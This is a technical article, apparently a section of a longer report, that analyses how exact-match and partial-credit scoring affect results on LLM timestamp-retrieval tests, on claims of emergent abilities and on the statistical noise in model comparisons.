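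These figures support the second half of the claim, that larger models make fewer off-by-one errors. They less clearly support the first half, that medium-sized models make more of them than small ones. McCammon says the smallest Gemini model has a high rate of these errors, which declines as the models get larger. The smallest OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, already gets 62% of the passages exactly right, so it hardly fits the description of a model that often fails outright. GPT-5 mini gave only 13 more exact answers than nano out of 180.

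### Why a middle class rises and then falls

A system that always misses makes no off-by-one errors, and neither does one that always gives an exact match. If a system improves from the first state to the second and makes some off-by-one errors along the way, its off-by-one rate must rise and then fall.

The location rate and the boundary rate make this easy to calculate. The share of off-by-one answers is the location rate times the share of located answers that are not exact. Suppose that both rates have the same value, *q*, and that they improve together:

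off-by-one share = *q*(1 − *q*)

| Location rate and boundary rate | Exact | Off by one | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 30% | 9% | 21% | 70% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| 90% | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Both abilities improve at the same steady pace in this calculation, though the rows for 10%, 50% and 90% alone could look like distinct stages, with a small model that misses, a medium one that often comes close and a large one that is usually exact. If models learn to find passages before they learn to mark the boundaries, off-by-one errors peak at a higher rate. For example, with a location rate of 90% and a boundary rate of 50%, 45% of answers are off by one.

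A stronger form of the claim is that a small model misses a given passage, a medium one is off by one on it, and a large one gets it exactly right. McCammon doesn't publish results for individual passages, but the totals show that many passages went straight from a miss to an exact answer between one tested model and the next. In JSON with the query last, Flash-Lite gave 13 exact answers and at most 63 that were off by one, for a total of at most 76. Flash gave 118 exact answers, so at least 42 of them were for passages that Flash-Lite had missed.

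The jump is larger in the layout that puts the query first and each sentence before its timestamps. Only about 9 of the three Gemini models' 540 answers (1.7%) were off by one in that layout. Flash-Lite had 80 exact answers and at most 9 off-by-one errors, so it had at least 91 misses. Flash had 175 exact answers, including at least 86 on passages that Flash-Lite missed. The test did not include a model between the two in size, which might have been off by one on those passages.

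### Three models in each family

Google and OpenAI have not disclosed how many parameters these models have, so "size" here means a model's rank within its family. The models may also differ in training, and they used different amounts of reasoning. When the query came last, GPT-5 nano used about 2,000 reasoning tokens at every passage length, nearly twice as many as the other models, so its results reflect both its small size and its longer reasoning.

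The differences between sizes also depend on where the passages are. In JSON with the query last, each model had 60 trials in each third of the transcript:

| Exact answers out of 60 | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48 | 41 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 59 | 37 |
| GPT-5 nano | 52 | 29 | 31 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58 | 29 | 38 |
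| GPT-5 | 59 | 52 | 56 |

GPT-5 mini did almost as well as GPT-5 in the first third of the passages, but no better than GPT-5 nano in the middle third. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 23 of its 24 errors in the last third, where it fell behind GPT-5 mini. Each third has only 20 passages, so a different selection could change how large these differences appear.

McCammon reports the same progression in a pilot with 12 models, most of them older. The pilot also used JSON with the query last. Each model had 54 trials across 18 passages. The exact rate was 5.6% for GPT-4.1 nano, 35.2% for GPT-4.1 mini and 70.4% for GPT-4.1. These three models do not reason before answering, so reasoning can't explain the differences between them.

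In the pilot's comparison of Gemini models, Flash-Lite got 5.6% exactly right, Flash 72.2% and Pro 87.0%. Size may not explain all of Flash-Lite's gap, because the default settings turned reasoning off for Flash-Lite and on for the other two. Among Anthropic's models, the small Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 11 exact answers, while the larger and newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 6. The pilot's tables support the claim that larger models are usually more accurate, but they give no off-by-one counts, so they can't show whether there is a stage of off-by-one errors between misses and exact answers.

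The pattern also fades when the query comes first, as McCammon acknowledges. In the layout with the sentence before its timestamps, Flash gave 175 exact answers, GPT-5 174 and Pro 173. That leaves too few errors to show a progression across the three models.

Relying on one transcript is less of a limitation for that layout than for the others, because McCammon also tested Flash with it on 1,800 passages from ten House and Senate transcripts from 1989 to 2025, with one try at each passage. Flash got 97.1% exactly right, almost the same as the 97.2% it got on the main transcript. But this run used only one model and the layout with the fewest off-by-one errors, so it doesn't test the claim about size.

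### Prompt layout

Prompt layout often mattered as much as the choice of model. GPT-5 mini gave 167 exact answers with the sentence first and the query before the transcript, the same number GPT-5 gave in JSON with the query last.

McCammon's earlier test of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning shows how the three classes changed. Each row of the table covers 180 answers:

| Order within each record | Query | Exact | Off by one | Miss |
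|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, start, end | before | 164 | 9 | 7 |
| Sentence, start, end | after | 148 | 21 | 11 |
| Start, sentence, end | before | 150 | 23 | 7 |
| Start, sentence, end | after | 99 | 38 | 43 |
| Start, end, sentence | before | 130 | 37 | 13 |
| Start, end, sentence | after | 70 | 66 | 44 |
| JSON (start, end, sentence) | before | 150 | 20 | 10 |
| JSON (start, end, sentence) | after | 94 | 51 | 35 |

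Moving the query to the front helped in all four formats. In total, misses fell by nearly three-quarters, from 133 to 37, and off-by-one errors fell by about half, from 176 to 89. When the query comes last, the model has to process the whole transcript before it reaches the quotation, so it can't compare each sentence with the quotation as it goes.

The order within each record had a different effect. When the query came first, moving the sentence from the start of the record to the middle left misses at 7 but raised off-by-one errors from 9 to 23. Moving it to the end raised misses to 13 and off-by-one errors to 37. The model still reached the right part of the debate almost every time but returned the wrong boundary more often. Either copying from a neighbouring record or confusing one sentence with another could produce this change.

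When the query came last, the two text layouts that start with a timestamp had nearly equal location rates, but one had 38 off-by-one errors and the other had 66. If misses, off-by-one errors and exact answers were points on a single scale of difficulty, the two error counts should have been similar.

The table also qualifies McCammon's conclusion that plain text generally works better than JSON. When both formats put the sentence last, JSON produced more exact answers, by 20 with the query first and 24 with the query last. The advantage of text came from moving the sentence forward. JSON puts braces around each record, which may help the model keep a sentence together with its times, though McCammon didn't test this. The labels "start_ms" and "end_ms" seem to matter little. Without them, the best layout still produced 88.3% exact answers, compared with 91.1% and 88.9% in two runs with labels.

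From the worst layout to the best, exact answers rose by 94, off-by-one errors fell by 57 and misses fell by 37. The fall in off-by-one errors equals 61% of the net gain in exact answers, and the fall in misses equals 39%. McCammon attributes 63% of the improvement to off-by-one errors that became exact and 36% to corrected misses, but does not explain the calculation.

Those percentages would fit a count of individual answers in which 60 off-by-one errors and 34 misses became exact and all 70 answers that were already exact stayed exact. Of the 94 newly exact answers, 63.8% would have been off-by-one errors and 36.2% misses. The 60 converted errors would also be 90.9% of the original 66 off-by-one errors, and McCammon states that 90% of them became exact. All three figures match if McCammon rounded down.

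On this reading, the net fall in off-by-one errors was only 57 because at least three misses became off-by-one errors.

At least 28 of the worst layout's 44 misses went straight to exact under the best layout, because the best layout had 164 exact answers and the worst had only 136 that were exact or off by one.

### Reasoning

McCammon tested the worst and best of these layouts again with different limits on how many reasoning tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use:

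| Limit on reasoning | Worst layout, exact | Tokens used | Best layout, exact | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 37.2% | – | 88.9% | – |
| Model decides | 73.3% | 687 | 95.6% | 712 |
| 1,000 tokens | 72.2% | 589 | 96.1% | 721 |
| 5,000 tokens | 76.7% | 710 | 96.1% | 653 |
| 20,000 tokens | 71.1% | 751 | 93.9% | 849 |

Reasoning raised the exact-match rate by 34 to 39 percentage points on the worst layout and by 5 to 7 points on the best. A higher token limit made no consistent difference, because the model used only about 600 to 850 tokens on average whatever the limit.

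Reasoning added fewer points on the best layout partly because there were fewer errors to correct. It reduced wrong answers by 54% to 63% on the worst layout (from 113 to between 42 and 52) and by 45% to 65% on the best (from 20 to between 7 and 11), so the proportional benefit was about equal. Even with reasoning, the worst layout scored at least 12 points below the best layout without it.

These results don't count off-by-one errors and misses separately, so they don't show whether reasoning helped the model find more passages or mark their boundaries. The first run of the worst layout had 70 exact answers, 66 off-by-one errors and 44 misses. Turning every miss into an exact answer would have given only 114 exact answers, but the runs with reasoning had 128 to 138. If the runs are comparable, at least 14 of the off-by-one errors must also have become exact, and possibly all 66.

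Reasoning helped Flash more in one hard layout than in another. In the six-model run, with JSON and the query last, Flash gave 94 exact answers without reasoning and 118 with it, a gain of 13 percentage points. In the worst text layout, it gave fewer than 94 exact answers without reasoning and 132 when it chose how long to reason. These figures come from different runs, but the gains differ enough that one layout's result is a poor guide to another's.

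More reasoning did not always mean better results, either. In the six-model run, models used two to five times as many reasoning tokens when the query came last as when it came first, but gave fewer exact answers. The typical number of tokens rose by about 100 for each extra sentence in the passage when the query came first, but was high at every length when it came last. McCammon suggests that in the second case the model has to work back through the whole transcript, however long the passage is.

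Reasoning also produced large gains in Zhang and colleagues' tests of positions in short lists, but only for some models. With up to 256 reasoning tokens on lists of 20 letters, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's accuracy rose from 63% to 94%. Nearly all of the gain was in queries that count from the end of the list. A model that reasons can write out the list and number the items, which would turn a backward query into an easy lookup.

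The 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 gained little or nothing, and on some tasks they did slightly worse. The difference between these models and Qwen3.6 can't be attributed to size alone, because Qwen3.6 is also a later generation. It uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token (the "A3B" in its name), fewer than the 4-billion-parameter model does. The 256-token limit may also have cut off the smaller models' reasoning.

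In the same study, increasing model size without reasoning had very uneven effects. On lists of 20 letters, the exact rate for finding an item by counting from the start rose from 22.9% for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to 83.9% for the 9-billion-parameter version. Counting from the end, it rose only from 5.8% to 16.1%. Zhang and colleagues scored only exact answers, so neither result shows whether the larger models' errors were closer to the target.

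### Small errors with their own causes

If off-by-one errors and misses have separate causes, a larger model can make fewer of both without its misses first becoming off-by-one errors. This seems to happen in arithmetic. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) sorts models' wrong answers to long additions into types. In a "close carry" error, the model carries a 1 when the column to the right adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. For example, failing to carry in 46 + 34 gives 70 instead of 80, so one digit is off by one. In a misalignment error, the model adds digits from the wrong columns.

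Of the answers that fitted either type, 9,347 were only close carries, 8,081 were only misalignments and 543 were both. For most models, the errors formed two clusters, with close carries needing few changes to correct and many misalignments needing a lot. Two clusters of timestamp errors, one a single sentence from the target and another far away, would suggest two causes, but McCammon's three classes are too broad to show whether such clusters exist.

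Even small errors can have different causes in different models. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models from 2024 and early 2025 the same lists of 3 to 15 items and asked how many items each list contained. Accuracy rose with size among the Qwen 2.5 models. On lists of common words, the 14-billion-parameter version got 58% right, the 32-billion version 70% and the 72-billion version 86%.

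The 32-billion-parameter version was right every time on lists of ten common words but only 5% of the time on lists of eleven, for which it tended to answer 12. For lists of fifteen, its wrong answers tended to be 14. These off-by-one answers reflect a bias towards even numbers. If they were nearly successful counts, an evaluator would expect the model to struggle with ten items too.

Other models of similar size made different errors. OLMo 2 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, repeatedly gave a few mid-sized numbers. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model often returned one fixed number for longer lists, while the 27-billion version tended to choose an even number near the right one. That resembles McCammon's progression from misses to near misses. But Meta's Llama 3.1 models tended to undercount at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, so the progression doesn't hold for every model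 family.

An explicit instruction to list the items first nearly eliminated the errors in the three models that Ait Hou and colleagues tested with it. Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B all scored 97% to 100%. Without that instruction, a version of Qwen 32B trained on the outputs of a reasoning model still did much worse on odd lengths than on even ones, so the ability to reason was not enough to remove the pattern.

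### A different kind of near miss

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, reports a much steeper change with size, but uses "near miss" in another sense. Rana asked four open models 2,256 factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of, without giving them any text to search. If a model answered wrongly, Rana asked it the same question with four answer options, in four different orders. The wrong answer counted as a near miss if the model then picked the right option in at least three of the four orders.

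By this definition, near misses made up 6% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and 60% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. As approximate shares of all answers, the results are:

| Model | Right | Near miss | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48% | 3% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 23% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 17% | 16% |

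The larger of the two Llama models has far fewer complete failures and many more near misses, which looks like the first half of McCammon's progression. Rana didn't test models above 9 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether near misses decline in larger models.

The larger model may have more near misses partly because it is better at answering multiple-choice questions. A model that picked options at random would be right in at least three of four orders about 5% of the time, so the small model's 6% is close to chance. A model that always chose the first option would be right in only one order and would never have a near miss.

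Rana also found evidence inside the models that these near misses differ from other errors. For each possible answer, Rana averaged the model's internal states over the questions where the model gave that answer. When the model made a near miss, the average for the right answer was typically the closest or second closest to the model's state for that question. For other wrong answers, the right answer's average typically ranked between fourth and eighth. These ranks are based on distance between internal states, not distance in the text.

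The two definitions can classify the same failure differently. In McCammon's best layout, at least half of Flash-Lite's answers were misses, but it made no errors in the short-context control. Under Rana's test, a wrong answer is a near miss if the model succeeds with fewer candidates. Many of Flash-Lite's misses would probably qualify, however far they were from the right sentence.

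## Do all-or-nothing scores make abilities appear suddenly?

In JSON with the query last, Flash-Lite got 7.2% of McCammon's passages exactly right, and the next larger Gemini model, Flash, got 65.6%. On a chart of exact answers against model size, the ability to find timestamps would seem to appear between the two. Since 2022, researchers have disputed whether jumps like this come from the models or from the scoring. If exact scoring hides gradual progress, a model that scores near zero may be close to succeeding.

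### Abilities that small models seem to lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above chance, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the curve from smaller models.

One of their examples is a set of problems in three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. Another is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than guessing, but models with 70 to 280 billion scored much higher.

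Wei and colleagues themselves considered the scoring rule a possible cause, warning that exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". To check, they took six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and measured LaMDA's cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability. On all six tasks, larger models had a lower loss even while the ordinary score stayed near chance.

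"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" calls all-or-nothing scoring "at best an incomplete explanation" for sudden jumps in ability, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, which have no long answer to get partly right. Three BIG-Bench tasks with text answers also showed a jump under every available metric, including some that give partial credit.

### How exact match steepens a gradual improvement

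Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the choice of metric can explain many of the reported jumps. Suppose that the right answer is *L* tokens long and that the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

exact-match rate ≈ *p*^*L*

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ *L*(1 − *p*)

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

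| Chance that each token is right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 0.1 |

Raising *p* from 0.50 to 0.70 removes two wrong tokens from the average answer but adds less than 3 percentage points to the exact-match rate. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 removes 0.9 of a token but adds more than 55 points.

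To connect *p* with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows:

loss = (*N*/*c*)^*α*, with *c* positive and *α* negative

*p* = e^(−loss)

As *N* grows, *p* rises smoothly towards 1, but the exact-match rate for a long answer stays near zero for much of that rise and then climbs steeply. Small tests make the climb look more sudden. At *p* = 0.50, the model gets about one answer in 1,024 exactly right, so it would score zero on a test of 180 independent questions 84% of the time.

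Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent. This affects the exact-match formula but not the expected number of wrong tokens, which is *L*(1 − *p*) for an answer of the right length, however the errors cluster. If errors clustered so completely that every answer was either wholly right or wholly wrong, the exact-match rate would equal *p* and rise only from 90% to 99% in the last step of the table.

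The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate accuracy per digit from published scores. In a survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) cite three-digit addition scores of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If the answer has three digits and the model gets each right independently, the chance of getting a digit right is the cube root of the score, or 22%, 43% and 93%. The exact score rises by about 6 points per doubling of model size between the first two models and by about 19 between the last two, so progress seems to speed up. The chance per digit rises by about 19 points per doubling and then by about 13, so progress slows down by this measure. The estimate is rough, because some sums have four digits and carrying makes the digits depend on each other.

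### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When answers had four or five digits, performance under exact scoring jumped as model size increased. The researchers also scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to add, remove or replace to correct the answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with size. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model was above chance under exact scoring.

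The largest of these models is 26 times the size of the next largest. With no model between them, the results can't show whether the exact score rose suddenly or gradually over that range.

Across BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues found signs of emergence in at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics. Exact match and the multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that Jason Wei had labelled by hand. The multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. When the researchers rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

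The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since it would also be high if evaluators used those two metrics more than others. Berti and colleagues also object to the threshold behind the count of five metrics. The test divides the range of scores across model sizes by the typical change in score from one size to the next, and a case counts as emergent only if the result exceeds 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5.

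In the third set of tests, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying several images correctly. These results show that a metric can produce a jump, but not that it produced the ones in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, not that language models can't have any.

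### Partial credit that is steep or misleading

Some partial-credit metrics change sharply when the error rate changes slightly, which weakens Wei and colleagues' finding that jumps persist under partial credit. BLEU, for example, counts the runs of one to four words that two texts share. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a three-word answer identical to the reference can score 0 because it contains no four-word run. In their simulations, BLEU and the related metric ROUGE-L-Sum fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly, for example from 5% to 10%. Their analysis does not cover BLEURT, a third partial-credit metric under which Wei and colleagues saw the jump.

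A smooth metric can mislead too. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. An answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit, so its edit distance from the correct answer is small, but it is off by 7,000. String similarity can mislead in the same way when used to score timestamps.

The Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge, according to Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. On a four-option exam with equal numbers of answers A, B, C and D, a model that is always certain of A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option a probability of 25% gets 0.75, even though neither model can tell a right option from a wrong one. Du and colleagues argue that only the largest model in the LaMDA test did better than guessing, but this depends on their assumption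 about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores.

### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 datasets after about every 43 billion tokens of training. They compared performance with pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of its training text. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems), performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, whatever the model's size.

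Du and colleagues found the same threshold on MMLU and C-Eval when they measured the probability of the right option and when they counted only Brier scores better than 0.75. They didn't repeat this check on the word problems, which they scored by exact match. Their result supports the claim that an ability can be absent and then present, but it is weaker evidence that the ability appears suddenly, because performance climbed gradually once the loss passed the threshold.

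Stronger evidence of sudden change comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs with different random starting weights. In one task, the model saw a sequence of numbers, then the beginning of the same sequence again, and had to continue it.

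The model's probability for the right token stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive checkpoints, which were usually 1,000 training steps apart. The answer is a single token, so *L* is 1 and the *p*^*L* formula can't account for the jump. Early progress can still be hard to see on a plot of probability, because a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is a hundredfold gain but looks flat. But Baherwani and colleagues also found a change inside the models. When they copied attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, the earlier model recovered most of the later one's performance.

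The jump came at different times in different runs, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) base a third position on this kind of variation. They trained hundreds of small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into one group that mostly failed and another that mostly succeeded. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump if the model at one size failed and the model at the next size succeeded.

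The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the largest loss on any token of the answer. That measure is continuous but almost as strict as exact match, because the worst token determines it. Their test on MMLU avoids this problem. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a 500-million-parameter Qwen model in 80 ways, then trained each version further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the versions again formed two groups, in both accuracy and ordinary loss.

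Other results are mixed. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) measured progress by how much higher a probability a model assigned to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. For most points of grammar, this margin grew over the same stretch of training as accuracy, so the continuous score gave little advance notice. By contrast, Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang that found no sharp jump on any of 12 benchmarks across two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. Pooling so many models could smooth out jumps that occur at different model sizes in different families. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

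### From tokens to timestamps

Late in the House debate, a correct answer consists of two seven-digit numbers, one for each boundary. It is more realistic to count the boundaries as the units, which makes *L* equal to 2, than to count the 14 digits. The model copies each number from the transcript, so choosing the wrong sentence changes several digits at once. In the D.C. example, one wrong choice made four of the seven digits of the start time wrong. If the model got each digit right independently, the exact-match rate would rise very steeply.

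With *L* = 2, the formula explains very little of the difference between Flash-Lite and Flash. If the two boundaries were independent, Flash-Lite's exact rate of 7.2% would mean it got each boundary right 27% of the time, and Flash's 65.6% would mean 81%. The gap between the models would shrink only from 58 points to 54.

The autoencoder test is a closer parallel because it counted an image only if its error was below a cutoff, just as exact scoring counts a timestamp only if it matches the target exactly. If the typical error shrank steadily as models grew, the exact score would stay at zero until that error reached zero.

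But errors don't have to shrink this way. A model that searches by wording may miss a passage completely at one size and find it at the next. Many answers went straight from misses to exact matches between Flash-Lite and Flash.

Long contexts may also make real jumps more likely. Baherwani and colleagues trained small models to predict rows of coloured cells, where each new cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The rule was just as simple in longer rows, but the models learned it more abruptly. With 512 cells per row, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned almost at once when the researchers steered its attention to the right cells. Position determines which cells matter in this task, and the researchers caution that searches based on content may behave differently.

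The choice of task matters as well as the choice of score. McCammon notes that OpenAI reported 100% recall for GPT-4.1 nano on needle tests with contexts of up to a million tokens. In McCammon's pilot, the same model got only 5.6% of the timestamps exactly right.

### Near misses as an early warning

Near misses can reveal an ability before exact answers become common enough to notice. If a model's location rate and boundary rate are both 10%, an evaluator would need about 300 independent passages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one exact answer, but only 32 for the same chance of seeing at least one off-by-one answer.

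Flash-Lite is a possible example. In JSON with the query last, it was probably off by one far more often than random guessing would explain. A developer who saw only its low exact rate might have concluded that the model could barely do the task. The near misses would have been a sign that a somewhat better model could do much more, as Flash did. But this is only one pair of models, and nobody made the prediction in advance.

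The warning could also be false. If a model is off by one because it copies a number from the neighbouring record, or because it favours even numbers, as one Qwen model did when counting lists, its near misses need not turn into exact answers as it grows. Even if the warning is real, the evaluator may not be able to predict when the change will come. Wei and colleagues saw LaMDA's loss improve before its scores rose, but could not use this to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

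They also found that on three multiple-choice tasks, the loss fell for right and wrong options alike until the models reached a certain size. The right answer may therefore become more probable for reasons unrelated to the question. *Memory as a cache* (2026) addresses a similar problem in retrieval. In its needle test, the context contains an eight-token key followed by a one-token value, and the key appears again at the end. Besides exact match, the test measures how much more probable the right value is after the right key than after a wrong one. This removes any advantage the value gets just from being in the context. Evaluators could similarly score each answer against the target of a different passage to see how often near misses happen by chance.

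Another way to get a signal from weak models is to make the task easier. In *Long Context Pre-Training with Lighthouse Attention* (2026), models with 530 million parameters scored near zero on the full needle test. A simpler version, with a single hidden digit and a 10% chance of guessing it, revealed differences of 4 to 8 percentage points between training methods. These differences show which method retrieves the digit better, but not how close any model is to passing the original test.

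### The data a proper test would need

To test whether near misses give early warning of an ability, researchers would need to use the same passages with many model sizes from one family, or with many checkpoints from one training run. They would also need several runs at each size, because a single result may be due to chance. For every answer, they would need to record its distance from the target and the probability the model gave to the right answer.

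No published study appears to combine all of this. The closest ones each lack something:

| Study | Model sizes | Checkpoints per run | Runs per size | Near misses counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCammon, six-model test | 3 in each of 2 families | final model only | 1 | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.5 | 3 | final model only | 1 | no |
| Baherwani and colleagues | 5 | 154 | 10 | no |
| *Long Context Pre-Training with Lighthouse Attention* | 1 | 1 | 1 for each of 5 methods | no |

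*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes scoring the same answers with exact match and a continuous measure, fitting a curve to the smaller models' continuous scores, and using it to predict the model size at which exact match should rise. A jump in the continuous measure would count against the scoring explanation. For timestamps, researchers could fit the location rate and the boundary rate separately, then multiply them to predict the next larger model's exact-match rate.

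The Pythia checkpoints would already allow a small version of this test. The models are too weak for a four-hour transcript, but they could find a quoted line in a list of short numbered lines and return its number. Near misses would be a useful early warning of exact retrieval if, in most runs, off-by-one answers became common several checkpoints before exact answers did, but not if both rose between the same two checkpoints.

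## Do rankings and long-context results change with the scoring rule?

The scoring rule can change comparisons between prompts or models, as well as trends across model sizes. In McCammon's test of eight prompt layouts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, switching from exact accuracy to adjusted accuracy reverses the order of only one of the 28 pairs of layouts, but it shrinks the gap between the best and weakest layouts from 52 percentage points to 21.

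### Three layouts under different credits

Three of the layouts with the query after the transcript show both effects. One puts each sentence between its start and end times ("sentence-middle" below), one puts it after both times ("sentence-last"), and one is JSON. The table gives their scores as the credit *w* for an off-by-one answer rises from 0 to 1:

| Layout | *w* = 0 (exact) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | *w* = 1 (adjusted) |
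|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-middle | 55.0% | 60.3% | 65.6% | 70.8% | 76.1% |
| JSON | 52.2% | 59.3% | 66.4% | 73.5% | 80.6% |
| Sentence-last | 38.9% | 48.1% | 57.2% | 66.4% | 75.6% |

Sentence-middle leads sentence-last by 16 points on exact answers, or 29 answers out of 180, but by only one answer on adjusted accuracy. A podcast producer would get 29 more usable clips from sentence-middle, but someone searching the recording by hand would hardly notice a difference.

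JSON and sentence-middle are the only pair whose order depends on the credit given for an off-by-one error. They tie at a credit of about 0.38. Sentence-middle leads by one point at 0.25, and JSON leads by 2.6 points at 0.75, the credit OOLONG gives a count that is off by one.

For the six models with reasoning, the gap between layouts is also narrower under adjusted accuracy than under exact accuracy. Average exact accuracy rises from 64% in the JSON layout with the query last to 84% in the layout with the sentence first and the query before the transcript. Average adjusted accuracy rises only from about 78% to 87%.

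Crediting near misses can also widen a gap. In the best layout, OpenAI's three models averaged 89.6% exact matches and Google's averaged 79.2%. Their off-by-one rates were 3.2% and 1.7%, so adjusted accuracy increases OpenAI's lead from 10.4 to 11.9 points. GPT-5 trails Flash by one exact answer, but if its adjusted accuracy is essentially 100%, as McCammon reports, it would move from second place to first or joint first.

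### How much of the difference is noise

JSON trails sentence-middle by five exact answers and leads it by eight on adjusted accuracy. Both gaps are small. When McCammon reran two of the eight layouts, exact answers fell from 164 to 160 in the best layout and from 70 to 67 in the weakest, so a lead of five is barely larger than the change between two runs of the same layout.

A rerun on the same passages also reveals only part of the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because the evaluator could have picked other questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how the two combine. For *n* questions, each answered *K* times:

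variance of the average score = (variance in difficulty + variance between answers / *K*) / *n*

More tries at each passage reduce only the second term, the variance between answers to the same question. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so the variance in difficulty is 1/12 and the variance between answers is 1/6. With 60 passages and three tries at each, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be 4.8 points. With 180 different passages and one try at each, it would be 3.7 points. On these assumptions, McCammon's 180 trials give the same precision as 108 independent ones. If the three tries at a passage always gave the same result, they would give the precision of only 60.

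The next table applies the two extremes to the layouts, treating each layout as a separate sample:

| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard error, all trials independent | Standard error, three tries always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: sentence-middle over sentence-last | 16.1 | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| Adjusted: sentence-middle over sentence-last | 0.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Exact: sentence-middle over JSON | 2.8 | 5.3 | 9.1 |
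| Adjusted: JSON over sentence-middle | 4.4 | 4.3 | 7.5 |

A difference is usually called statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. The 16-point difference easily meets this threshold if the trials are independent, but narrowly misses it if they are as dependent as possible. Neither difference between JSON and sentence-middle is significant, even if the trials are independent.

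A single passage could also move the tie point a lot. The tie would come at *w* = 0.2 if three of JSON's off-by-one answers on one passage had been exact, and at *w* = 0.5 if three of its exact answers had been off by one. Two more passages answered correctly on all three tries would have given JSON 100 exact answers, enough to lead at every value of *w*.

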